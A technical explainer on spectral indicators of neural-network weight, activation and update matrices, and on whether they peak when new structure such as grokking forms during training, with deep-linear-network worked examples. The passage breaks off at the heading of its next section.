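# Do spectral indicators of neural networks peak when new structure forms during training?

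## What do these indicators measure, and what would count as a genuine transition?

A spectral indicator is a single number that summarises the singular values of a matrix inside a neural network. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches its principal directions, and together they form its spectrum. Most layers of a network multiply their input by a matrix of learned weights, which training adjusts over many small steps to lower a loss, a measure of error on the training data. Stable rank, effective rank and the largest singular value are all spectral indicators. They take little compute to calculate at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the network part-way through training) and don't require labelled test data.

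A network can build a new internal structure, such as a procedure for adding two numbers, while its loss curve barely moves. To find that structure, researchers have to examine the network's internals by hand. An indicator that changed direction whenever such a structure formed would spare them much of this work. Some researchers interpret changes of direction in these indicators as signs of new structure. Others attribute many of them to the optimizer (the rule that converts errors into weight changes), to weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights), or to the way the indicator is calculated. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, since papers use one name for different formulas, and "peak" and "transition" each refer to several different events.

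### Singular values, and three matrices to take them from

Any real matrix $W$ factors as

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top,$$

which is its singular value decomposition. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions, the columns of $U$ are perpendicular output directions, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. The matrix turns the $i$-th input direction into the $i$-th output direction and stretches it by $\sigma_i$. The sum of the $\sigma_i^2$ equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix (the square of its Frobenius norm), and a convenient name for this total is energy.

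The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) reports that the weight matrices of well-trained networks almost always keep full rank, so ordinary rank is nearly useless for tracking how they change. Training changes the sizes of the singular values, so researchers use substitutes for rank that depend on those sizes.

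They compute these substitutes on three kinds of matrix. A weight matrix $W$ holds the learned parameters of a layer. An activation matrix holds the layer's outputs, with one row for each input. An update matrix is the difference between the weights at two checkpoints. In a purely linear layer, inputs with covariance $C$ produce outputs with covariance $W C W^\top$, so the activation spectrum depends on the data as well as the weights and can disagree with the weight spectrum. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* that whole networks can also reorganise their activations without a proportional change in the weight spectra.

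Rank indicators can even move in opposite directions during training. In *TGO-I*, Kapil and Upla (2026) trained a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and the effective rank of its activations rose in nearly every layer. In a small image classifier that Martin and Mahoney trained, the stable rank of one weight matrix fell by half. The results do not conflict, because the networks and indicators differ, but anyone who expects rank to fall as a network learns has to specify which matrix they mean.

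Indicators can also give different results for the weights and for their updates. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training of small language models with five methods that use fewer resources by confining the weights or their updates to a few directions. On the trained weights, only GaLore closely tracked ordinary training in stable and effective rank. On the updates between checkpoints, Fira came close as well. The study had one run per method and model size, so the ranking could change with a new random seed.

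### The random bulk and its edge

Training usually starts from random weights, and a random matrix already has a spread-out spectrum. Take a matrix with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, $N \ge M$, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and let $Q = N/M$. As the matrix grows, the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^\top W / N$ (the squared singular values of $W$, divided by $N$) settle into the Marchenko-Pastur law, with density

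$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{Q}{2\pi s^2}\,\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda^+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda^-)}}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda^\pm = s^2\left(1 \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)^2,$$

and no mass outside the interval from $\lambda^-$ to $\lambda^+$. This is the bulk, and $\lambda^+$ is its edge. In terms of the singular values of $W$ itself the upper edge lies at $s(\sqrt{N} + \sqrt{M})$. A singular value beyond the edge is an outlier.

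In a finite matrix, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around the edge by an amount that shrinks like $M^{-2/3}$. Martin and Mahoney estimate that this fluctuation is at most about 0.02 for the layers they studied, where $M$ is roughly 400 or more, so most outliers are obvious and only marginal ones need a statistical test.

The bulk of the spectrum provides a baseline for these indicators. For a square random matrix of width 512, which has no structure, the limiting law gives a stable rank of about 128 (a quarter of the width), a participation ratio of 256, and an effective rank of about 310 for the squared singular values. All three are below 512 because the singular values in the bulk are not all equal.

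### The indicators

The spectral norm is the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$. It is the only quantity on the list that does not depend on the other singular values.

Stable rank divides the energy by the square of the spectral norm:

$$\mathrm{srank}(W) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it varies continuously with the matrix. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) gives this continuity as the reason to prefer it in numerical work. Rudelson and Vershynin call the same quantity the numerical rank in *Sampling from Large Matrices*. Others have called it the effective rank, though that name now usually refers to a different quantity.

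Effective rank in its usual sense comes from Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*. They wanted a version of rank that an optimisation method could minimise, which is impractical with an integer. They scale the singular values to sum to one, treat them as probabilities, and exponentiate the Shannon entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread):

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots}, \qquad \mathrm{erank}(W) = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}.$$

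The result equals $k$ when $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero. Multiplying the matrix by a constant or rotating it does not change the result. This definition uses the $\sigma_i$ without squaring them, but many later papers square them first, which makes a large difference.

RankMe is the effective rank of an activation matrix. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *RankMe* for image networks that learn without labels. They add a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to each $p_i$ for numerical stability and estimate RankMe from 25,600 samples. Their evidence comes from comparing 110 separately trained networks, so it offers little basis for interpreting a turn within one run. They also advise comparing only runs of the same training method, since rank is one of several influences on performance.

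The participation ratio uses squares in place of logarithms:

$$\mathrm{PR}(W) = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}.$$

Normalised spectral entropy omits the exponential and divides the entropy by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1. Truong and colleagues compute it from the eigenvalues of the activation covariance and divide by $\log d$, where $d$ is the layer width. Martin and Mahoney compute it from the squared singular values of a weight matrix and divide by the logarithm of the matrix's ordinary rank. The two denominators agree when the matrix has full rank.

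The outlier count is the number of eigenvalues above $\lambda^+$. It depends on an estimate of $s^2$, which the outliers inflate unless they are removed first. Shivagunde and colleagues use a cruder measure, the number of singular values above a fixed cutoff of 0.1. That number changes even if the whole matrix is only scaled up or down.

The heavy-tail exponent, alpha, describes the upper end of the spectrum when no clean edge separates the bulk from the outliers. It is the exponent in $\rho(\lambda) \sim \lambda^{-\alpha}$, fitted to the largest eigenvalues of $W^\top W$. A smaller alpha means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues. Its value depends on where the fit starts, so it is the least robust of these indicators.

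Three of these indicators belong to one family. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial written for personality psychologists, derives them from the Rényi entropy, a generalisation of Shannon's. With $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, the effective number of dimensions of order $q$ is

$$n_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this becomes the exponential of the entropy. At $q = 2$ it is the participation ratio, and as $q$ goes to infinity it becomes the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, which is the stable rank if the $\lambda_i$ are squared singular values. A higher $q$ puts more weight on the largest eigenvalues and gives a smaller number. Del Giudice considers the infinite-order version too insensitive for most purposes because it ignores how the variance spreads below the largest eigenvalue. That insensitivity is useful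 for detecting a single direction separating from the rest.

### One large singular value and a hundred small ones

A paper could report any of four numbers as the dimension of the same matrix. If a matrix has one singular value of 10 and one hundred of 1, the squared singular values sum to 200 and the largest is 100, so the stable rank is $200/100 = 2$. The participation ratio is $200^2/10{,}100$, or about 4. If one squares the singular values before taking the entropy, the large one has probability ½ and each small one 1/200, which gives an effective rank of exactly 20. Without squaring, the large one has probability 1/11, and the effective rank is about 89.

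The table shows what happens when the matrix changes in four ways.

| Singular values | Spectral norm | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank, squared | Effective rank, not squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, and a hundred of 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 3.96 | 20.0 | 89.2 |
| Top doubles: 20, and a hundred of 1 | 20 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 4.1 | 72.8 |
| Tail halves: 10, and a hundred of 0.5 | 10 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 4.1 | 72.8 |
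| Half the tail vanishes: 10, and fifty of 1 | 10 | 1.50 | 2.24 | 7.0 | 40.9 |
| Tail merges: 10, and twenty-five of 2 | 10 | 2.00 | 3.85 | 10.0 | 22.9 |

When only the top value grows, every column changes, but effective rank without squaring changes least, by 18 per cent. When half of the tail disappears, effective rank without squaring falls by more than half, while stable rank falls by a quarter. In the last row, the tail keeps its energy but occupies fewer directions, which leaves stable rank unchanged and reduces effective rank without squaring by three quarters.

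The second and third rows agree in every column except the spectral norm, because doubling the top singular value and halving all the others produce the same spectrum up to an overall factor, which all the rank measures ignore. A rank measure therefore gives the same curve whether a network strengthens one direction or weight decay shrinks all the others. Plotting the spectral norm alongside the rank measure separates the two cases with no extra computation.

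How strongly an indicator responds also depends on the current shape of the spectrum. Let $p_1$ be the top direction's share of the energy and $H$ the entropy of the squared spectrum. If $\lambda_1$ grows by one per cent, then to first order stable rank falls by $(1 - p_1)$ per cent and effective rank falls by $p_1(H + \log p_1)$ per cent. In the example above, $p_1$ is a half, so stable rank falls by 0.5 per cent and effective rank, the more sensitive of the two, falls by 1.15 per cent. In a layer of width 512 with a single outlier that holds one per cent of the energy, stable rank falls by 0.99 per cent and effective rank by about 0.01 per cent.

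Real weight matrices tend to look more like that layer. Martin and Mahoney trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and examined a 512 by 512 weight matrix before and after. The bulk kept its shape and a few outliers emerged. Because the largest eigenvalue rose from about 3.2 to about 7.2 while the energy hardly changed, the stable rank fell by roughly half. Over the same training run, normalised entropy fell from 0.92 to just below 0.91. Exponentiating the entropy gives the effective rank, which fell from about 310 to about 290, or 6 per cent. Someone who plotted only the entropy could easily have missed the change that halved the stable rank.

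The eigenvalues of an activation covariance matrix are already the squared singular values of the centred activations, up to a constant, so applying the stable-rank formula to that matrix squares the spectrum a second time. Kapil and Upla do this, defining stable rank as $\sum_i \lambda_i^2 / \lambda_1^2$, where $\lambda_i$ are the covariance eigenvalues. For the 10-and-ones spectrum, their formula gives 1.01 where the ordinary stable rank is 2, and doubling the top singular value changes it only to 1.0006, a difference too small to see on a plot. The appropriate quantity for a covariance is the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest, which *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) calls the intrinsic dimension. Kapil and Upla also report its reciprocal, which they call spectral anisotropy.

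Effective rank has the same double meaning. The formula gives the squared version when applied to a covariance matrix and the version RankMe uses when applied to the activation matrix, so two papers could report 20 and 89 for the same network. Estimates also depend on sample size. Del Giudice shows that small samples spread the estimated eigenvalues too widely and so underestimate the dimension, most severely when the variables are nearly uncorrelated. An activation indicator needs the same inputs at every checkpoint, as in Kapil and Upla, who use a fixed set of 1,000 validation images.

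### What people mean by a peak

In the plainest sense, an indicator peaks when its value rises and then falls. Whether an event produces a peak depends on the indicator. If the energy stays constant, for example, the spectral norm is highest exactly when the stable rank is lowest, because the spectral norm is in the denominator of the stable rank.

A minimum, or trough, is therefore just as good a candidate. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, trained 4,084 small networks on synthetic data. In 187 runs, the stable rank of the activations dropped to 1.5 or below and later recovered. Of these, 83 per cent reached a training loss under 0.001, compared with 27 per cent of all other runs. The association is strong, but it is with success at fitting the training data, and Gowda and Mittal did not identify any structure that formed at the trough. They also recorded ranks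 only at epochs 1, 10, 50, 100, 200 and so on, so the timing of a trough is imprecise. A trough can also result from a training setting. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, tracked a measure of how far weights and activations concentrate on the same directions. It dipped early in training before it rose, and they traced the dip to a large batch size, meaning many examples in each training step.

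Other authors use "peak" to mean the steepest change. The entropy curves of Truong and colleagues don't peak in the ordinary sense. They decline steadily after an initial plateau, and the event of interest is when they cross a threshold near 0.61. Such a step can be real, but every curve that changes is steepest somewhere, so a steepest point alone is weak evidence of a transition. In Kapil and Upla's network, for example, most layers gained entropy quickly in the early stages and slowly afterwards, as any rising quantity does when it levels off.

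The last meaning, which comes from physics, is a maximum of fluctuations between runs. One trains the same network from many random seeds and plots the variance of the indicator across seeds at each step. Suppose the indicator jumps from $a$ to $b$ at a time that varies from seed to seed. When a fraction $f$ of the runs has jumped, the variance is

$$f(1 - f)(a - b)^2,$$

which is largest when half of them have. The variance curve then has a clean peak although no single run has one. It marks the median time of the jump, and it requires enough seeds to estimate a variance.

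To test whether an indicator peaks at a transition, researchers have to choose one of these meanings before they look at the curves. Five indicators, three kinds of matrix, twelve layers and four kinds of peak give 720 combinations, and a few of them will coincide with almost any event by chance.

### What people mean by a transition

One kind of transition is a jump in a score. The standard case is grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Truong and colleagues credit the first description to Power and colleagues in 2022, who trained small transformers on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock). Training accuracy becomes nearly perfect early, but accuracy on unseen examples stays poor for thousands of steps before it climbs. Shehper and Vaswani turn this into a rule: a network has memorised when its training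 accuracy is above 99 per cent and its validation accuracy is below 50 per cent, and it has grokked when both are above 99 per cent. They checked every 20 epochs, so the timing of the event is accurate to about 20 epochs. Networks never grokked on four of their twelve arithmetic tasks, which is useful because a good indicator should not peak on those.

A change in an internal mechanism differs from a jump in a score, and is closer to what people want a spectral indicator to detect. Researchers know the mechanism for modular addition. As Truong and colleagues recount, Nanda and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that had grokked the task and found that it adds numbers using a discrete Fourier transform, which represents each number as a set of waves. They divided its training into three phases: memorisation, formation of the Fourier circuit, and cleanup of what the network had memorised.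 A circuit that forms over a stretch of training need not be complete, or even useful, when the score jumps, so an indicator could be on time for the jump but late for the circuit's formation, or vice versa.

In language models, the mechanisms whose formation researchers date most often are attention heads. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and attention heads are the components that move information between positions. At each position, a head copies in a weighted mixture of information from the earlier tokens. Each head has its own small weight matrices, and some heads develop recognisable functions during training. One well-known kind finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Researchers can test for this behaviour directly, without computing singular values, by giving the model random sequences that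 repeat.

The third use of "transition" is for a change in the spectrum itself. Martin and Mahoney write that entropy and stable rank "display a transition" during training, by which they mean that the two curves fall. This is fine as a description, but it cannot validate a spectral indicator, because the indicator is a function of the spectrum. A fall in stable rank always means that the spectrum has changed, whether the network has learned something, forgotten something or only undergone weight decay, so testing the indicator against this kind of transition cannot give a negative result.

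Agreement among indicators can also be circular, though less severely. Kapil and Upla checked whether their trends held across several spectral measures, and found that effective rank, spectral entropy and participation ratio rose together while anisotropy fell. But their effective rank is the exponential of their spectral entropy, so those two always move in the same direction, and the other two are computed from the same eigenvalues. The agreement among the four measures is therefore not much more than one piece of evidence.

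Testing an indicator without circularity requires a transition dated by other means, and runs in which that transition never happens. Truong and colleagues used the rise in test accuracy as their target. In all ten of their transformer seeds, entropy fell below the threshold before accuracy rose. In multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention, entropy also collapsed, but the networks never grokked. The preprint needs some care, since it reports a correlation of −0.248 that lies outside its own confidence interval of −0.049 to 0.050. The perceptron result is still informative, because a purely spectral definition of the transition would have counted this failure as a success.

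*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) has a larger set of controls. Its indicator is the difference between the second and third singular values of a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly successive updates overlap. This difference fell by a factor of between 15 and 110 in all 12 runs that grokked. It fell comparably in one of the 24 control runs, which lacked weight decay or used operations that do not grok. The indicator therefore distinguishes the two groups well, but the paper's interpretation of it is shakier. The paper interprets the fall as the top two values separating from the rest, yet a shrinking difference between the second and third means that those two are drawing together or that all the updates have become smaller. In addition, all 12 control runs on the same operations as the grokking runs had weight decay switched off, so comparing runs on those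 operations cannot separate the effect of grokking from that of weight decay. Only the six control runs that kept weight decay, on operations that do not grok, can help separate the two, and the single false alarm was one of them.

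## What should the spectrum do when a network learns one direction at a time?

A deep linear network is a chain of weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them, so it computes a single linear map, $W = W_L \cdots W_1$. Its training is still nonlinear because the loss depends on a product of layers, but under a few assumptions the training equations have an exact solution. That solution gives the time at which the network learns each part of its task, so we can work out what an indicator should do at a transition.

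### When a two-layer network learns each mode

Suppose we train a two-layer network to match the outputs of a target matrix $M$, with squared-error loss and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. We use gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The singular value decomposition splits $M$ into modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength $s$. We also assume that the network's singular directions already match those of $M$, and that its two layers contribute equally to every mode.

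Each mode then evolves independently of the others. If the layers hold the values $a$ and $b$ for a mode, the network's strength in that mode is $u = ab$, and

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b(s - ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a(s - ab),$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. With $a = b$ these combine into $\tau\, du/dt = 2u(s-u)$. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved this equation in 2013. Their solution, as restated by Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, is a sigmoid:

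$$u(t) = \frac{s}{1 + \left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}.$$

Growth is slow while $u$ is tiny, speeds up, and levels off at $s$. Setting $u = s/2$ gives the time at which the network has half learned the mode:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right).$$

Stronger modes are learned earlier and faster. A mode takes about $2.2\,\tau/s$ to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its full strength from any small start, so $u_0$ affects only the wait before the climb. During these waits the network stays near saddle points, where the loss is almost flat but can still decrease in some directions, so the literature calls the process saddle-to-saddle learning.

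### Three modes

With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, $u_0 = 0.001$ and $\tau = 1$, the half-times are 1.04, 1.90 and 3.45. The table shows the singular values of the end-to-end map $W$ over time and the indicators computed from them, with effective rank in its usual unsquared form.

| Time | Singular values of $W$ | Loss | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 10.49 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
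| 0.50 | 0.054, 0.007, 0.003 | 10.27 | 1.69 | 1.02 |
| 1.04 (first mode half learned) | 2.03, 0.06, 0.01 | 4.32 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 1.50 | 3.90, 0.34, 0.02 | 1.87 | 1.36 | 1.01 |
| 1.90 (second mode half learned) | 4.00, 1.00, 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.73 | 1.06 |
| 2.50 | 4.00, 1.83, 0.13 | 0.39 | 2.04 | 1.21 |
| 3.45 (third mode half learned) | 4.00, 2.00, 0.50 | 0.13 | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| End | 4, 2, 1 | 0 | 2.60 | 1.31 |

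Both rank measures fall from 3 towards 1 and then climb. Stable rank reaches its minimum at $t = 1.04$ and effective rank at about 1.07, so both minima coincide with the first transition. The later transitions raise both measures. Neither measure rises and then falls, so neither has a peak. The spectral norm rises once, with the first mode, and then stays flat.

The upward steps are also hard to count. If each mode finished before the next began, effective rank would pause at 1, 1.89 and 2.60. In the table it passes through 1.89 without pausing, because the third mode is already growing. Effective rank rises by about 0.85 per unit of time at the second transition, then slows to about 0.33 and stays close to that rate through the third, so the third mode hardly produces a separate step. Stable rank has a flatter stretch between those two transitions, but the third mode raises it by only 5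 per cent, from 1.25 to 1.31.

The spectral norm of $W$'s rate of change does peak near the three half-times, with heights of about 8, 2 and 0.5, because each mode grows fastest when $u = s/2$, at a rate of $s^2/2$. In this model, an indicator computed on updates can therefore peak at a transition even when the same indicator computed on the end-to-end map does not. But it adds little, because the slope of the loss curve shows the same three transitions.

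### The fall in rank comes before the learning

By $t = 0.5$, stable rank has completed 99 per cent of its fall, but the loss has dropped by only 2 per cent and the strongest mode has reached just over 1 per cent of its final size. Rank measures do not depend on overall scale, so they fall when one singular value outgrows the others, even while all of them are tiny.

The length of this lead depends on the starting size $u_0$. While the modes are small, each grows like $e^{2st/\tau}$, so the ratio of the second to the first shrinks like $e^{-2(s_1 - s_2)t/\tau}$. This ratio does not depend on $u_0$, but the time the first mode takes to emerge does. Starting from one millionth instead of one thousandth moves the first half-time from 1.04 to 1.90, but stable rank still reaches 1.02 at $t = 0.5$. The fall in stable rank therefore doesn't show when the transition happens. The minimum matches the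 timing of the transition better, but it is very shallow, with stable rank staying within about 0.02 of its lowest value between $t = 0.5$ and $t = 1.5$. The trough in effective rank is easier to locate.

The worked example starts with its directions already aligned, which no real network does. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) removed that assumption in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*. They set one layer to zero and gave the other a small random start, whose squared size is proportional to a number $\rho$. The network's singular directions then line up with the target's within a time that does not grow as $\rho$ shrinks, while its singular values and loss stay where they began. The singular values and loss change on a longer timescale, proportional to $\ln(1/\rho)$. By time $c\ln(1/\rho)$, the network has recovered the singular values above $1/(2c)$, provided it has enough hidden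 units. This is the same law as the half-time formula with $\tau = 1$, so a random start does not change the order or timing of the modes. Simulations in 500 dimensions agreed with the predicted curves.

A matching trough can appear in accuracy. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, trained classifiers from very small weights and saw accuracy rise early, drop sharply and recover much later. They attribute the drop to a bottleneck. At first the tiny output matrix contains a mixture of all the target's modes, which already ranks the classes well. The strongest mode then outgrows the rest, making the matrix nearly rank one and swamping the information that separated the other classes. Accuracy recovers as further modes grow. For one synthetic task, they prove an extreme version in which accuracy approaches 100 per cent, falls to 0 and returns to 100.

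Accuracy was usually lowest around the time the loss began to fall noticeably, which is also when the rank trough occurs in the three-mode example. So the trough does affect what the network can do. But the network classifies worse at the bottom of the trough than it did before, and the structure that lets it classify well forms while rank is rising.

A network with a single weight matrix can learn the same map, but in a different order. Gusev and colleagues note that gradient flow moves this matrix in a straight line from its start to the solution, so all modes grow at the same relative rate. On the three-mode target, effective rank then falls from 3 to 2.60 without a trough, even though the task and the final spectrum are the same and only the order of learning differs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy wells appeared in linear networks with two and three layers but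 not in the one-layer version.

The wells also appeared in nonlinear networks, including a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In a network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, two measures of diversity dropped near the bottom of the well: the share of hidden neurons that contributed to the class scores and the share of classes that the network predicted. These measures are not singular values, and the paper does not claim that the spectrum behaves the same way in nonlinear and linear networks.

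### What blurs the steps

*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, a survey by Wendin and Altafini (2025), explains that a network learns its modes one after another when it starts near the origin, and all at once when it starts far from it. In the three-mode example with $u_0 = 0.5$, the two strongest modes reach their half-way points at times 0.24 and 0.27, and effective rank dips only to about 2.47 before settling at 2.60, a dip that someone plotting the curve would probably ignore.

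Modes of similar strength merge for a related reason. The time between two half-times is roughly

$$\frac{\tau}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s_2} - \frac{1}{s_1}\right)\ln\frac{1}{u_0},$$

and it has to exceed the $2.2\,\tau/s_2$ that the weaker mode needs for its own climb. For strengths that differ by a factor of two, this requires $u_0$ below about 0.00015, which is why the steps in the table overlap. Modes of strength 4 and 3.9 would reach their half-way points only 0.02 apart, and the trough would bottom out near 2 instead of 1. Martin and colleagues take this to its limit. When the number of modes grows in proportion to the size of the network, the separate steps merge into one continuous process, with nothing left to count even though the network still learns the strong modes first.

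More depth has the opposite effect and moves the transitions further apart. In a three-layer network, the growth equation given by Corlouer and colleagues becomes $du/dt = 3(s-u)u^{4/3}$ in units where $\tau = 1$. If $u$ starts at a small value $u_0$, the wait is about $u_0^{-1/3}/s$, a power of the starting size instead of a logarithm. With $u_0 = 0.001$, the waits for the three modes are roughly 2.5, 5 and 10.

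A random starting bulk obscures the steps in some indicators more than in others. Suppose the map has 100 dimensions, the target has the same three modes, and every direction not yet learned keeps a singular value of 0.02. Effective rank starts at 100 and is 8.6 after the network learns the first mode, 8.7 after the second and 9.6 after the third, so the second transition changes it by about 1 per cent. Stable rank is 1.00, 1.25 and 1.31 at the same points, almost exactly as it was without the bulk. The two measures differ because, after the first mode, the unlearned directions hold a third of the summed singular values, which affects effective rank, but a negligible share of the summed squares, on which stable rank depends.

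The analysis so far concerns the end-to-end linear map. A nonlinear network has no such map, so researchers measure individual layers instead. In a balanced linear network, every layer has the same nonzero singular values, and with two layers these are the square roots of the end-to-end ones. A layer's effective rank therefore falls and rises at the same times as the end-to-end map's, but by less. In the two-layer case, it falls from 3 to about 1.8 and ends at 2.9, while the end-to-end map's falls from 3 to 1.17 and ends at 2.60. In deeper networks, the layers' singular values are higher roots of the end-to-end ones, so the effective rank changes even less.

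Balance between neighbouring layers depends on the setup, and Wendin and Altafini explain that starting near the origin makes it hold approximately. Without weight decay, gradient flow conserves any imbalance, so a layer that begins with a large random component can keep it throughout training. Two networks can also compute the same map with quite different layer spectra, since multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the output unchanged.

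### Noise from random batches

In practice, networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. Corlouer and colleagues found that a six-layer linear network with five modes to learn still learned them in the same descending order as under ordinary gradient descent, but took longer. The steps in rank should therefore still appear despite the noise, although their timing will shift.

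The noise has a peak of its own. Corlouer and colleagues derive how strongly the batch-to-batch randomness jostles a mode of strength $s$. For a network with $L$ layers, learning rate $\eta$, batches of $b$ examples and error-free labels, the variance per unit time is

$$D(u) = \frac{2\eta}{b}\,L^2 (s-u)^2\, u^{4(L-1)/L}.$$

The noise is near zero before the network learns the mode, and it returns to zero afterwards because there is no error left to fluctuate. It peaks at exactly $u = s/2$ with two layers and at $u = 0.6s$ with four. The derivation assumes balanced, aligned weights, but the noise measured in experiments peaked in the same way when these conditions held only roughly.

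Corlouer and colleagues accurately describe this as noise that predicts when the network will finish learning a feature. But $D$ is $2\eta/b$ times the square of the mode's growth rate, so it peaks when the mode is growing fastest and gives no earlier warning than the growth itself. Label noise can remove the peak. In a two-layer network, the peak disappears once the scale of the label noise exceeds half the mode's strength, so weak modes lose theirs first. Calculating $D$ also requires the target's singular directions, which nobody has for a language model.

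### A linear transformer, and a case where rank does peak

*Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (Mainali and Teixeira, 2025) extends the theory to attention. It studies in-context learning, which means learning a task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights. The model has one attention head, without the usual nonlinearity. The prompt contains pairs $(x, y)$ related by a hidden matrix, followed by a new $x$, and the model must predict the matching $y$.

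Training again splits into independent directions, this time the principal directions of the inputs. Let $a$ be the product of the two relevant weights along a direction where the inputs have variance $s$. It follows

$$\tau_s \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\left(1 - \frac{a}{a_\infty}\right), \qquad \tau_s = \frac{1}{\eta P s^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $P$ the number of training tasks. This is the same sigmoid, with a timescale that depends on the square of the variance, so the directions separate more strongly than in the earlier example.

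The final values differ in that $a_\infty$ is close to $1/s$ for long prompts, so the direction the model learns last ends up the largest. For example, variances of 4, 2 and 1 give final values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. After the model learns the first direction, stable rank is about 1. It rises to 2 when the second direction equals the first, then falls to 1.25 as the second grows larger. It rises again to 2.25 when the third direction equals the second, and ends at 1.31. Stable rank therefore peaks twice, and with these variances each peak comes when the new direction reaches half its final value. Effective rank also peaks, at about 2.9 during the last transition, before settling at 2.60.

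So the theory allows peaks. A rank measure rises in steps when each new direction stays smaller than those before it, and it can peak when a new direction overtakes an old one. We can't predict which will happen just from knowing that a network learns one direction at a time.

Mainali and Teixeira focus on the dips in effective rank. They expected it to fall while the fastest direction dominates and to recover as the others catch up, and their model behaved this way. To reveal the later stages, they introduced the marginalized effective rank, which is computed by removing the singular value assumed to have converged first, taking the effective rank of the rest, and repeating. Each stage should then produce its own minimum. In the three-mode example, with the top singular value removed, effective rank falls from 2 to a minimum of about 1.19 at $t = 1.92$, close to the second mode's half-time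 of 1.90, where the ordinary effective rank only rises.

They then applied the measure to ordinary attention-only transformers with one to four layers. They averaged it over two sets of matrices in the attention heads, the query-key matrices, which determine where a head attends, and the output-value matrices, which determine what it copies. In models with two or more layers, which can do the in-context task, the measure dipped around the time the ability emerged, most clearly in the query-key matrices. The marginalized curves had several minima. In the one-layer model, which fails the task, the effective rank of the output-value matrices only rose.

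The one-layer model is a useful but weak control, because it differs from the others in architecture as well as in what it learned. A better control would have the same depth and fail to acquire the skill. The timing evidence is a visual match between averaged curves and a shaded stretch of training, and the extra marginalized curves make a chance match more likely. Mainali and Teixeira suggest that the steady rise in rank reflects undifferentiated learning or fitting noise, but the rank curve alone can't establish either.

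### Rank jumps that do not happen in training time

Rank can also jump as a researcher varies the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that has the same effect here as weight decay. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, solved this case for linear networks. They vary the penalty strength $\beta$ and examine the network at the end of training.

With one hidden layer, a mode of strength $s$ survives only if $\beta$ is below $s$. For strengths of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, the trained network has rank 0 when $\beta$ is above 0.95, rank 1 between 0.95 and 0.55, rank 2 between 0.55 and 0.3, and rank 3 below 0.3. Each new singular value grows continuously from zero, so effective rank has no sudden jump even though ordinary rank increases by one. With more hidden layers, the singular value jumps. With two hidden layers and inputs of unit variance, the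 best solution acquires a mode when $\beta$ drops below about $0.4\,s^{4/3}$, and the mode enters at half its unpenalised strength. A network can get stuck on either side of such a jump, so the value of $\beta$ at which it switches depends on its history.

Ladewig and colleagues found something similar in a nonlinear network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST. Under strong regularisation, the effective rank was comparable in all layers and jumped at the values of $\beta$ where accuracy changed. When $\beta$ was below about 0.02, the layers' effective ranks diverged and the singular values no longer appeared suddenly. They interpret this to mean that the linear description fails under weak regularisation.

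Ladewig and colleagues call their cascade a static analogue of saddle-to-saddle learning. The two share a cause, since the saddles that a network passes during training become stable once the penalty is added. But the horizontal axis of their plots is $\beta$, so a jump along it separates two end states. The cascade supports the idea that rank counts the directions a network has learned, at least under strong regularisation, but it doesn't show when the network learned each direction within a single run.

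## Does a singular value leaving the random bulk show that something has been learned?

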